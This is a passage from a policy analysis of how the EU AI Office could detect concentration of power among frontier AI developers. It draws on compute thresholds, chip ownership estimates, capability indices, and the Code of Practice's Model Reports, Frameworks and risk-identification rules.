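The number of models above a fixed compute threshold has probably already risen while the number close to the leader fell. In Kumar and Manning's historical counts from Epoch's database of notable models, the number above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, rose from 3 to 19 between 2021 and 2023. Over the same period, the number within a factor of ten of the largest model fell from 19 to 11. The trend is less clear very close to the leader, where the number within about a factor of three went from 4 to 5. These are small counts of models rather than companies, so they don't prove that companies were dropping out.

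The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. The gap between a model that just reaches the threshold and the largest training runs therefore grows by a factor of 16 to 25 every two years. A cumulative count of models above the threshold also can't fall, even if most of their developers have stopped competing.

In the most cautious scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment levels off and only one or two developers can keep paying for the largest training runs, so just three models a year come near the frontier. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP still rises from one or two in early 2025 to 61 by 2030. In the middle scenario it reaches 235, with 11 models a year near the frontier. The cautious scenario has fewer models from early on, about 10 by 2027 compared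 with about 30, but the total rises steeply in both, so a growing count alone would not show which scenario was under way.

Kumar and Manning use a more revealing figure, the share of a year's total training compute that goes into the largest single model. A share of 50% means at most two developers can be working at that scale, while 5% allows up to twenty. The share was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and about 10% in 2024. However, a low share doesn't rule out concentration, since one company could train all twenty models itself.

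Their forecast also isn't evidence that the field is opening up, because they built that expectation into it. They adjusted the future values of the share downwards, reasoning that newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral were joining the established labs, although Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff a year before the paper came out.

The AI Office could do better than a count without any new law. It could use the compute estimate it receives for each notified model to work out how many separate companies have trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, and whether that number is falling. A 30% error in the estimates would hardly matter over so wide a range. The result would cover only training compute, with all the weaknesses above, but the number would at least fall if one company pulled far ahead.

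### The dispute over raising the threshold

By mid-2025 there was broad agreement that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was out of date. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, published by the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Code's chairs listed possible remedies, including a higher threshold, a quick way for providers to contest their classification, and tests based on capability. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year.

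The Commission can update the threshold by itself, and it planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus later left the threshold unchanged.

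A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would identify frontier models better. On Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates that high, and Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that 24 models will reach it by the end of 2026. But the higher threshold would exclude companies just behind the leaders, such as Mistral, the only EU company on the list, whose largest listed model is at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office needs to know about these companies to judge concentration, because a single high threshold would give the same count for three leaders with thirty close competitors as for three leaders with none.

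The other option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning expect that to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues see three drawbacks, the most serious being that such a threshold may miss models that use better methods to reach similar capability with less compute. Developers also could not plan around a threshold that another developer's training run might move, and the leading labs could influence it through what they chose to disclose.

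### Who holds the chips?

Training compute describes one model and doesn't show how many chips a company has left for experiments, for the next model or for running millions of copies of the current one. The leading companies now have so many chips that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is small by comparison. A million H100 chips at half speed could perform that much computation in about six hours, if one training run could use them all.

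Researchers compare chip stocks in H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into the number of H100s with the same top speed. Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, published in September 2026, are these:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Whose chips, mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
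| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover the Chinese labs, so the table can't show how far ahead of them the American labs are.

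Ranking companies by the compute they own gives a different order. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Google DeepMind can't use all of Google's compute, since the total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes chips that Google rents to customers or uses for search and advertising.

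The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can be applied to chips because the owners' shares add up to a whole. Meta owns roughly 10% of the total. If Google owns 25% and the other three companies split the rest of the five companies' 71% equally, the five contribute about 1,200 points, well below the American threshold of 1,800. An unequal split would raise that figure somewhat. If chips are grouped by their owners' home country instead, the American share alone contributes at least 71², or about 5,000 points.

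Renting also complicates this, because it can move a large amount of computing power from one developer to another without any chip changing owner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a 2026 deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Such a deal gives the owner some power over the renter. How much depends on the contract, which is a matter for the cloud investigations under competition and platform rules.

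The same article estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15–20% of the compute in operation. It also projects what would happen if the two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch calls the illustration naive, and the money for such growth may well run out. Still, a shift that large would be among the clearest possible signs of concentration, and it could happen without changing the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

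The Act's threshold doesn't give the AI Office this kind of data. Erben and colleagues suggest ways to get it, though their purpose is to catch undeclared training runs. Cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks do, and regulators could keep a map of big computing clusters and their owners. But Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act lets the Commission demand cloud companies' records, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

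### Measuring capability directly

Tests of what models can do avoid many of these problems, because scores reflect improvement whether it comes from better methods, distillation, later training or longer reasoning. But individual tests quickly stop being useful, because once every leading model scores 95%, the results no longer separate them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this by combining many benchmarks. It uses models' scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test, and new, harder tests can extend the scale upwards.

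Such an index can show how far ahead the leading developer is, which the compute threshold can't. Suppose the best score has been rising by 12 points a year and the leader is 3 points ahead of the next developer. That lead equals about three months of progress. If it grew to 18 points, it would equal a year and a half of progress, but the number of models above 10^25 FLOP might not have changed.

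An index can only include models that outsiders can test, so it comes later than a compute estimate and misses models that a company has kept private. Scores also depend on how much compute testers allow for each question. A general average can hide a large lead in one field, such as cyberattack or biology, where a lead might matter most.

### The threshold as a first filter

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the AI Act's compute thresholds as "unidimensional" and as a departure from the Act's technologically neutral approach. Erben and colleagues accept many such criticisms but defend the threshold for a narrower purpose. They think it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that officials know which ones to examine more closely. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

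That defence is convincing for risk management. A filter that lets in some harmless models creates paperwork for their developers, and one that works before training finishes gives officials time to prepare. It also helps somewhat with detecting concentration, because it gives the AI Office the names of nearly all the companies that can afford very large training runs. But Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at only about $7 million, so the filter now also catches many companies that are far behind the leaders.

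Someone then has to study the models the filter catches. When the Code's chairs finished their work in July 2025, they complained that the AI Office had too few staff, who were too busy with urgent deadlines, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They asked the Office to set up a foresight unit to do this.

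## What do providers have to tell the AI Office?

Providers must keep technical documentation for every general-purpose model, except free and open-source models outside the systemic-risk tier. If a model is in that tier and its provider has signed the Code of Practice, the provider must also write a Model Report on that model and a Framework describing how it assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. The AI Office gets the Model Report and the Framework without asking, but it has to request the technical documentation.

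### Technical documentation

Annex XI of the AI Act sets out what the technical documentation must contain. Its first section applies to all providers and its second only to providers of systemic-risk models. The Code's *Transparency Chapter*, published by the European Commission, lets signatories cover the first section by filling in a standard form. For the second, they keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI products, and their tests and safety measures.

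The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the provider's legal name, the model's size and release dates, the training data, how people in the EU can get the model, and the compute and energy used in training. The AI Office can see the model's size and training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities see only a size range and the compute's order of magnitude.

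Some of these fields reveal more about concentration than their labels suggest. Providers enter the training time in both calendar days and hardware days, where one chip running for one day counts as one hardware day. Dividing hardware days by calendar days gives the average number of chips in use. In the form's examples, training takes 90 days, 400,000 A100 days and 200,000 H100 days, which comes to about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s if both ran throughout. For a frontier model, this calculation would give a minimum for the computing power its developer has access to.

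Another field covers the models that the provider used to generate synthetic training data, so it could reveal reliance on distillation that compute figures don't show. Officials could see whether several providers named the same model. The answers may lack detail, though, because a provider that had used a competitor's model without permission would have an obvious reason to be vague, and the recommended length for the whole answer is 300 words.

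The form also has a field for the original model if the new one is a modification. This records which companies build on other companies' models, but only for the few whose changes are large enough to make them providers themselves.

Two other fields collect some, but not all, of the information a monitor would need. Providers report how much computation the finished model needs for a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Officials could combine that with a company's total number of chips to estimate how much work its models could do at once, but the form has no field for the total. Providers may also enter "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or compute supplier has not given them the necessary information, and they should then state what kind is missing. That would show that the company depends on someone else's data centre, but not necessarily whose.

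To collect these forms, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and ask only for items strictly necessary at the time for its tasks under the Act. Routinely collecting all the forms to map the market would be hard to justify unless officials could connect it to one of those tasks.

### Forecasts in the Framework

In its Framework, a signatory looks further ahead by dividing its main systemic risks into tiers, or levels of capability at which it would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's Framework, has three tiers for cyberattack. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public resources do, or some technical help with known methods. A model in the second tier can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier can find and exploit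 unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions. The signatory must also give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it, and reassess the Framework at least once a year while its model is on the market.

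These forecasts are probably the most useful part of the documents for detecting concentration. If one company expected to reach the top cyberattack tier in four months and its rivals expected to need two years, officials would learn of the expected gap before the model existed.

Each company defines its own tiers and forecasts when it will reach the next one. Suppose the leader has reached tier 2 and expects to reach tier 3 in a year, while a follower at tier 1 expects to reach tier 2 in three months. Going by the dates alone, the follower looks nine months ahead. Officials could correct for this if the two companies' tiers were roughly equivalent, but the Code doesn't require that.

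The tiers also concern dangerous capabilities. Signatories must define them for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A large lead in drug discovery might not show up under any of these. General ability does count under loss of control, where OpenAI's top tier is a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects. Officials would learn a lot about who expects to lead from a date for reaching that tier, although OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

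The public can't make these comparisons. OpenAI's summary lists the tiers but gives no dates for reaching the next ones. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers. But the Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from the versions they publish, and that would often include forecasts of their own progress.

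### Combining the forecasts

Signatories may base their estimates partly on aggregate forecasts that they produce with other providers. They could do this in the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which exists to make companies apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

A joint forecast would help most by forcing companies to agree on what they are forecasting. They can't combine their dates until they share a definition of, for example, a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack alone. The AI Office could also use that definition to compare individual companies, which is difficult when each has its own tiers. Officials could use the combined forecast as a benchmark and question a company whose own forecast was far from it.

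The aggregate figure would be of little use for detecting concentration. Suppose five companies expect to reach an agreed level of capability in 3, 17, 18, 20 and 22 months. The median is 18 months, and the first company leads the second by 14 months. If the first company's forecast were 16 months, the median would still be 18, but its lead would be only one month. Officials need the gap between the first and second forecasts, or at least the full spread.

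Sharing the forecasts could even make a gap harder to see. A company that expects to be far ahead may doubt its estimate when it learns that everyone else expects to take longer, and move its date towards the median. The companies' forecasts would then converge even though their models had not. The AI Office could avoid this by collecting each company's estimate before showing anyone the combined result. Competitors would then also avoid exchanging detailed development plans, which could raise competition concerns.

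### The Model Report

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market, so a model that never reaches the market may never have one. Much of the report is an argument that the model's risks are acceptable, with evidence from tests. Measures 7.1, 7.3 and 7.5 of the European Commission's chapter set out three other parts that are relevant to concentration.

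Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes how people have used its model and how it expects them to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is the closest match to Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop. But a company could write only that its engineers use the model for coding, which would be true whether the model saved them an hour a week or ran most of their experiments. Officials would learn much more from figures on the share of research work the model does and the time this saves. They have good reason to ask for these figures, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk.

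Measure 7.3 requires a company to give a high-level description of the "techniques and assets", including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop its model over the next six months. The company must also describe how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capability from its current ones. The Code's glossary doesn't define "assets", so one company might include a new data centre while another mentions only datasets and software. The Code also treats statements about future plans as subject to change, so a single statement is limited evidence of what a company will do. A series would be more informative, because officials could check each set of plans against what the company later released.

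Measure 7.5 covers material changes in the "systemic risk landscape". Its examples include scaling laws (regular relationships between inputs such as compute and a model's performance) that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, new architectures that use compute much more efficiently, and a training technique that makes it easier to spread a training run over several sites. Knowing about such discoveries would help officials interpret the compute figures that providers report.

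The same discovery can increase or reduce concentration, depending on who has it. A more efficient architecture gives its inventor a lead while it stays secret, but lets smaller companies catch up once it spreads. Easier distributed training could help a company that has several modest data centres but no giant one. The AI Office receives reports from competing companies, which do not see each other's reports, so it could find out whether one developer or several have made the same discovery. However, signatories need to report such discoveries only where they are relevant to assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company could leave out one that merely made it much more competitive.

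The test results in the report help officials judge who has the most capable models. Signatories must supply all results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Where applicable, they also compare the scores with human performance and between versions of the model. They don't have to compare them with the scores of competitors' models, although the Code suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as one way to gather background information. Officials could make the comparison themselves if two companies had used the same test under similar conditions. Each company chooses its own tests, so any overlap would depend partly on luck, or on officials persuading companies to include some common tests.

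An exemption from the Code's security rules could provide a little more evidence. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anybody can download a more capable one. A company that relied on this exemption would in effect admit that its model was behind the best open ones. If several companies did so at once, officials would know that a strong open model was putting pressure on closed ones.

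Signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will be out within a month, or its risks are no greater than those of a model already judged safe. Six-monthly updates are frequent enough to follow a shift like the loss of GPT-4's lead. The first report can be up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version. The interim version must include any material changes in the risk landscape, but the company can leave the six-month plans and the account of how it uses the model for the full report.

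Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example on compute use and test results. Forecasts and plans are even harder to verify, because there is nothing to check them against when they are made. A company may also have reason to overstate or understate them, since investors like to hear that it is ahead and regulators may scrutinise it more if it is.

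### Who is responsible inside the company

The Framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories assign four responsibilities. Oversight of the company's risk management typically goes to a board committee. Executives such as the head of research have "risk ownership", meaning they manage the risks. An executive who doesn't also run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring. Internal auditors often provide assurance, which means checking for the board that the risk management works.

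The European Commission published guidance on this in October 2026. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It interprets the Code's wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. Commitment 8 also requires companies to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

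A company could follow the checklist fully without disclosing anything about its owners. The four responsibilities show who must act if a model becomes dangerous, but an executive responsible for a risk may hold no shares in the company. The control that matters for concentration includes the power to appoint those people, overrule them or decide who gets the model.

OpenAI's summary names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, so an official who relied on that name alone would record an Irish company as a frontier AI developer. The summary makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk. Material changes to the Framework go to both that board and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The summary leaves out who appoints the Irish directors, how votes are divided among OpenAI's investors, and what rights Microsoft has.

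In the Framework, signatories must describe whether, and by what process, input from external actors, including governments, affects their decisions to develop, release or use models. The Model Report then states whether such input informed the decision on that model. If a cloud supplier had a contractual say over releases, a candid company would mention it here. A large shareholder with the same influence through a board seat might not count as an external actor.

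### Information that no document requires

None of the standard documents has a field for shareholders, voting rights, cloud contracts, total compute or privileged users. This table gives the nearest item for each:

| Information | Nearest item in the documents |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | The provider's legal name |
| Voting rights | Whether and how outside input affects decisions |
| Cloud contracts | Information on training energy that a supplier has not given the provider |
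| Total compute | Training compute and hardware days for one model |
| Privileged users | Distribution channels and the level of access each gives |

The AI Office could therefore use these documents to answer some of the opening section's five questions much better than others. It could learn more than any public source offers about who has the most capable models, at least for dangerous capabilities. It could learn how much computing power went into one model, but not how much the company holds. It would learn almost nothing about who owns or directs the developers.

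The Code does define independence for another purpose: an outside evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. The AI Office could ask providers much the same question about each other. The answers would show which apparent competitors share an investor or rely on one another for computing, and a company's lawyers would need only days to prepare them.

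Companies hold information about privileged access, but it doesn't normally reach the Office. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories should protect unreleased models by authorising only the people and software that need access, and by checking this at least every six months. They should also keep a register of every device and location where they store a model's parameters. The Model Report describes these protections but doesn't list the people who have access. A company that released a model only to vetted customers would describe the scheme as a safety measure but wouldn't have to name the customers.

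The documents contain even less information about dependence. The Code lists the number of business users and end-users among the possible sources of risk, so a thorough Model Report might include those numbers. But providers do not have to estimate how many customers could switch to a competitor or how long switching would take.

### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Meta, which had refused to sign from the start, was not on the list, and nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Of the five American developers whose chips Epoch AI counted, Meta is therefore the only one that has not promised to supply a Framework and Model Reports.

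The list of companies signed up to the EU's AI Code is shorter than it was in August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign. A company can leave the list because it withdrew, merged or closed, so the fall is not in itself a sign of concentration.

There is no public list of systemic-risk models, and the list of signatories cannot replace one. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, companies may sign the safety chapter even if they neither have such a model nor intend to build one. Many of the 21 signatories are small or specialised developers that are unlikely to be near the frontier.

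Companies that do not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act and show that they do. They need the Annex XI documentation, and if they have systemic-risk models they must assess and reduce the risks. But the Act doesn't mention Frameworks or Model Reports, so a non-signatory can show compliance in another way, without forecasting its next risk tier or giving its six-month plans. The AI Office would have to ask Meta or DeepSeek for that information. This seriously weakens comparisons between companies, because a missing forecast from one leading developer could hide the gap in capability that officials were looking for.

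Companies have reasons to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Less scrutiny would weaken monitoring if it meant officials asked fewer follow-up questions about vague answers, but signing doesn't stop them from asking. Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only formal EU technical standards create a legal presumption that they comply (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

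### Public summaries of training data

Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model, whether or not they have signed the Code. These summaries give outsiders a rare chance to check how well providers comply with a disclosure rule. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports one such check by a research group and was published five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

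The researchers searched for summaries by hand because simple web searches often failed to find them. They graded the summaries for transparency and usefulness against the Act and the Commission's explanatory note, using a method based on their peer-reviewed paper. They found 39 summaries and had evaluated 38. Most received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Providers commonly named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and no provider listed the specific websites it had crawled itself.

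The lab also believes that 20 models lack a summary, not counting older models whose providers have until 2027. That figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not owe a second summary if Sol is built on Luna and is not different enough to count as a new model. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones within a family. The number of summaries therefore depends on how providers publish them as well as on how many models there are, so it is not a reliable measure of the market.

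The results for Chinese developers are more worrying for anyone monitoring concentration. The lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax, and none from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or several others with recent models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was reportedly comparable to the larger American models. Outsiders who relied on the summaries would miss some of the strongest competition to the American companies.

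## Must providers assess concentration of power as a risk?

The Code of Practice requires signatories to consider concentration of power, but they have to analyse it in depth only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk. The Code leaves that conclusion largely to them. A signatory's Framework and Model Reports cover the systemic risks it has identified, so the AI Office is much more likely to learn about concentration from these documents if signatories treat it as one of those risks.

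### Two ways for a risk to qualify

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out two ways to identify systemic risks. One is a fixed list in Appendix 1.4 of four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include concentration of power.

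The other route is open-ended. The signatory lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. Appendix 1.1 provides five broad types of risk to start from (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. The examples include risks to economic security, risks to democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power".

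The Code's glossary doesn't define concentration of power. The phrase could mean a government's power over its citizens, a company's power over a market, or the power of a few executives inside a company. A signatory could therefore write about authoritarian governments buying its model without mentioning its own power.

The words "will draw upon" probably oblige a signatory to consider concentration when compiling the list, but the signatory can still drop the risk after analysing it. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected to the same kind of discretion in an earlier version, which largely left providers to judge whether election interference was serious enough to count. But signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office can ask a company why it left concentration out.

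The AI Office can also influence what goes on the list. Signatories must take into account relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel sends them or publishes. If the Office published an analysis of how automated AI research could concentrate power, every signatory would have to consider it in its next full assessment. The Office could do this without any change to the Act or the Code, and signatories would find it harder to justify dismissing the risk in one line.

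### What a full assessment would add

A company that did identify concentration as a systemic risk would have to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather information from outside the company, run relevant tests on its model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring the risk after release. The AI Office could then read the company's own account of how far ahead it was and how likely its lead was to grow. Assessments from several competitors would be even more useful, because each company would probably have to explain which of the others it regarded as the leader.

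However, the rules are looser for concentration than for the four specified risks. For any risk beyond those four, signatories may use other criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable, and they have to forecast dates only for risks that have tiers. Concentration depends on the gap in capability between companies, so a signatory could plausibly argue that tiers based on its own model's capabilities are unsuitable, and then give the AI Office an assessment without a forecast.

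The Code's remedies fit concentration badly too. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take measures such as keeping the model off the market, restricting access or improving security. These make sense if the danger is that a criminal will get hold of the model, but if the danger is that only one company has a capability, keeping the model off the market leaves that company with sole access to it. Signatories also promise to stop developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable, which would deal with the problem. But the company itself would decide whether the risk was unacceptable, and it would then have to halt its most valuable project because the model had become too capable.

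### How the wording changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by independent experts and released that November, listed six main systemic risks, including the use of models to automate AI research and development. The draft's stated concern about automation was that faster progress could lead to unpredictable models, and it did not mention who would own them. Concentration of power was not on the list, although signatories could add other risks, including threats to economic security and human agency.

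Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of the company's comments on the draft, objected that automated research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at most contribute to other risks. Hugging Face also thought the list followed the priorities of a few large developers. It argued that the drafters had almost entirely missed the most likely source of systemic harm, careless commercial use of models as they became universal infrastructure. Its example was a worldwide outage like the one a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. Hugging Face has an interest here, since its business depends on the smaller and open developers it thought the list would disadvantage. But its point about infrastructure also concerns dependence, because an outage spreads further when more organisations rely on the same supplier.

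In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put automated research under "loss of human oversight" and added a secondary list of risks that signatories had to consider. That list included single points of failure caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The draft also gave the criteria for choosing the main risks, such as whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model's provider could assess it. Concentration would have done poorly on the second criterion because no provider can see the whole market.

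The phrase about reliance on a few models was gone by March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the main list to the four risks that remain today. The drafters wrote that some of the risks they had considered for the list were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. One of the laws they named was the Digital Markets Act, which governs the market power of the largest online platforms in the EU. They didn't specify which risks they had left out, but naming that law suggests that they saw market power as mainly a matter for other laws. They also deleted a measure under which signatories would have documented how many business users and end-users they had, saying that the AI Act did not require it.

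Concentration of power first appeared in the final text of July 2025, and Appendix 1 gives no reason for the addition. The final text also made the open-ended route stricter. Under the third draft, signatories had to select a further risk only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it, whereas the final Code requires them all to compile a list and work through it. Concentration of power has a secondary place in the Code, but it is in a list that every signatory has to use.

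### Would a lead in AI research qualify?

Suppose a company's new model can do nearly all the work of its AI researchers, and the company progresses twice as fast as a result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a calculation of what this would mean. If developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency with which they use it each year, their models improve as if compute had grown ninefold. A company progressing twice as fast would improve as if its compute had grown 81-fold. After a year, it would be ahead of a rival that started level by a factor of 81 ÷ 9 = 9, or one year of normal progress. After two years, it would be two years ahead.

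Appendix 1.2 of the Code treats all three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk as essential. A lead in AI capability therefore counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, affects the EU market, and can spread along the value chain.

The word "specific" causes the most difficulty. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read it. On the strictest reading, a risk counts only if the most advanced models alone pose it. Hardly any risk would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Concentration of power would certainly not qualify, because people were concentrating power long before AI existed. On the loosest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if older ones share it, so almost every risk would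 qualify. On the middle reading, the most advanced models must pose a significantly higher level of risk than others. Hacker and colleagues would like a looser rule, but they conclude that the middle reading fits the Act best, partly because one of its recitals describes systemic risks as increasing with models' capabilities.

The company's lead in research qualifies under that middle reading, because only frontier models come close to doing a researcher's whole job. A model that can do that job changes how fast the company progresses, while one that completes lines of code saves each researcher some time.

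The company would probably also have a significant impact on the EU market, because a developer one or two years ahead could take customers from all its competitors and set its own prices. Hacker and colleagues worry that officials might read "market" in a purely economic sense and so exclude harms to fundamental rights or democracy. This narrow reading would matter more for a seizure of political power, whose economic effects might be indirect, than for commercial concentration.

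Spread along the value chain is harder to show. Hacker and colleagues interpret this as a risk passing from a model into the services and applications built on it. A research lead starts inside one company and affects others in the chain only when that company sells better models and the others come to depend on them. The Act requires only that the risk can spread this way, so a research lead probably meets this requirement, but a company's lawyers could reasonably dispute that.

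The Code also lists six contributing characteristics, and several apply here. The risk could develop quickly, a small number of actors could cause a disproportionate effect, and the result could be difficult to reverse. It is uncertain how difficult reversal would be. Competitors might never catch up if the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe is strong, but GPT-4's early lead did not last. Either way, contributing characteristics cannot make up for a missing essential one.

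A company couldn't dismiss the risk just because no developer has such a lead yet. In the Code's recitals, signatories accept that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks.

### Does the risk come from the model or from its owner?

A serious objection is that signatories commit to identifying systemic risks "stemming from the model", while the risk of concentration seems to come from the provider's position and conduct. If ten independent companies had the same model, each could automate its research and none would pull ahead, so the concentration would disappear even though the model's capabilities were unchanged.

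The Code's list of possible risk sources gives this objection some support. The list includes the ability to automate AI research, a model's ability to improve itself, access to computing power, the way a company releases its model, and the numbers of business users and end-users. It does not include ownership, market share, exclusive contracts or a company's total stock of chips. The experts who chaired the drafting also favour a narrow approach, suggesting in their July 2025 statement that the Commission announce, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

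But the list is explicitly non-exhaustive, and several of its entries have little to do with the model itself, such as the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Cyberattacks are treated as a risk from models even though they require an attacker, so concentration can be too, even though it requires an owner. The Act also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from the development, marketing or use of their models, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The wording therefore covers a company that uses its own model to outpace everyone else.

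The case for including a research lead is stronger than the case against, because such a lead comes mainly from the model's capabilities. The argument is much weaker for a company that becomes dominant by buying its competitors or signing an exclusive deal with a cloud supplier, because it could do either with a mediocre model. Even a generous reading of the Code would therefore be unlikely to require providers to report on mergers, shareholders or supply contracts.

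### Systemic risk in finance and platform law

Hacker and colleagues think the problem is the Act's concept of systemic risk. The concept comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system will break down, rather than one part of it. One bank's collapse is a systemic risk if other banks have lent to it and their losses bring down still more banks. To measure that risk, regulators have to study the links between banks as well as the soundness of each one. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of individual models, which Hacker and colleagues say contradicts decades of research.

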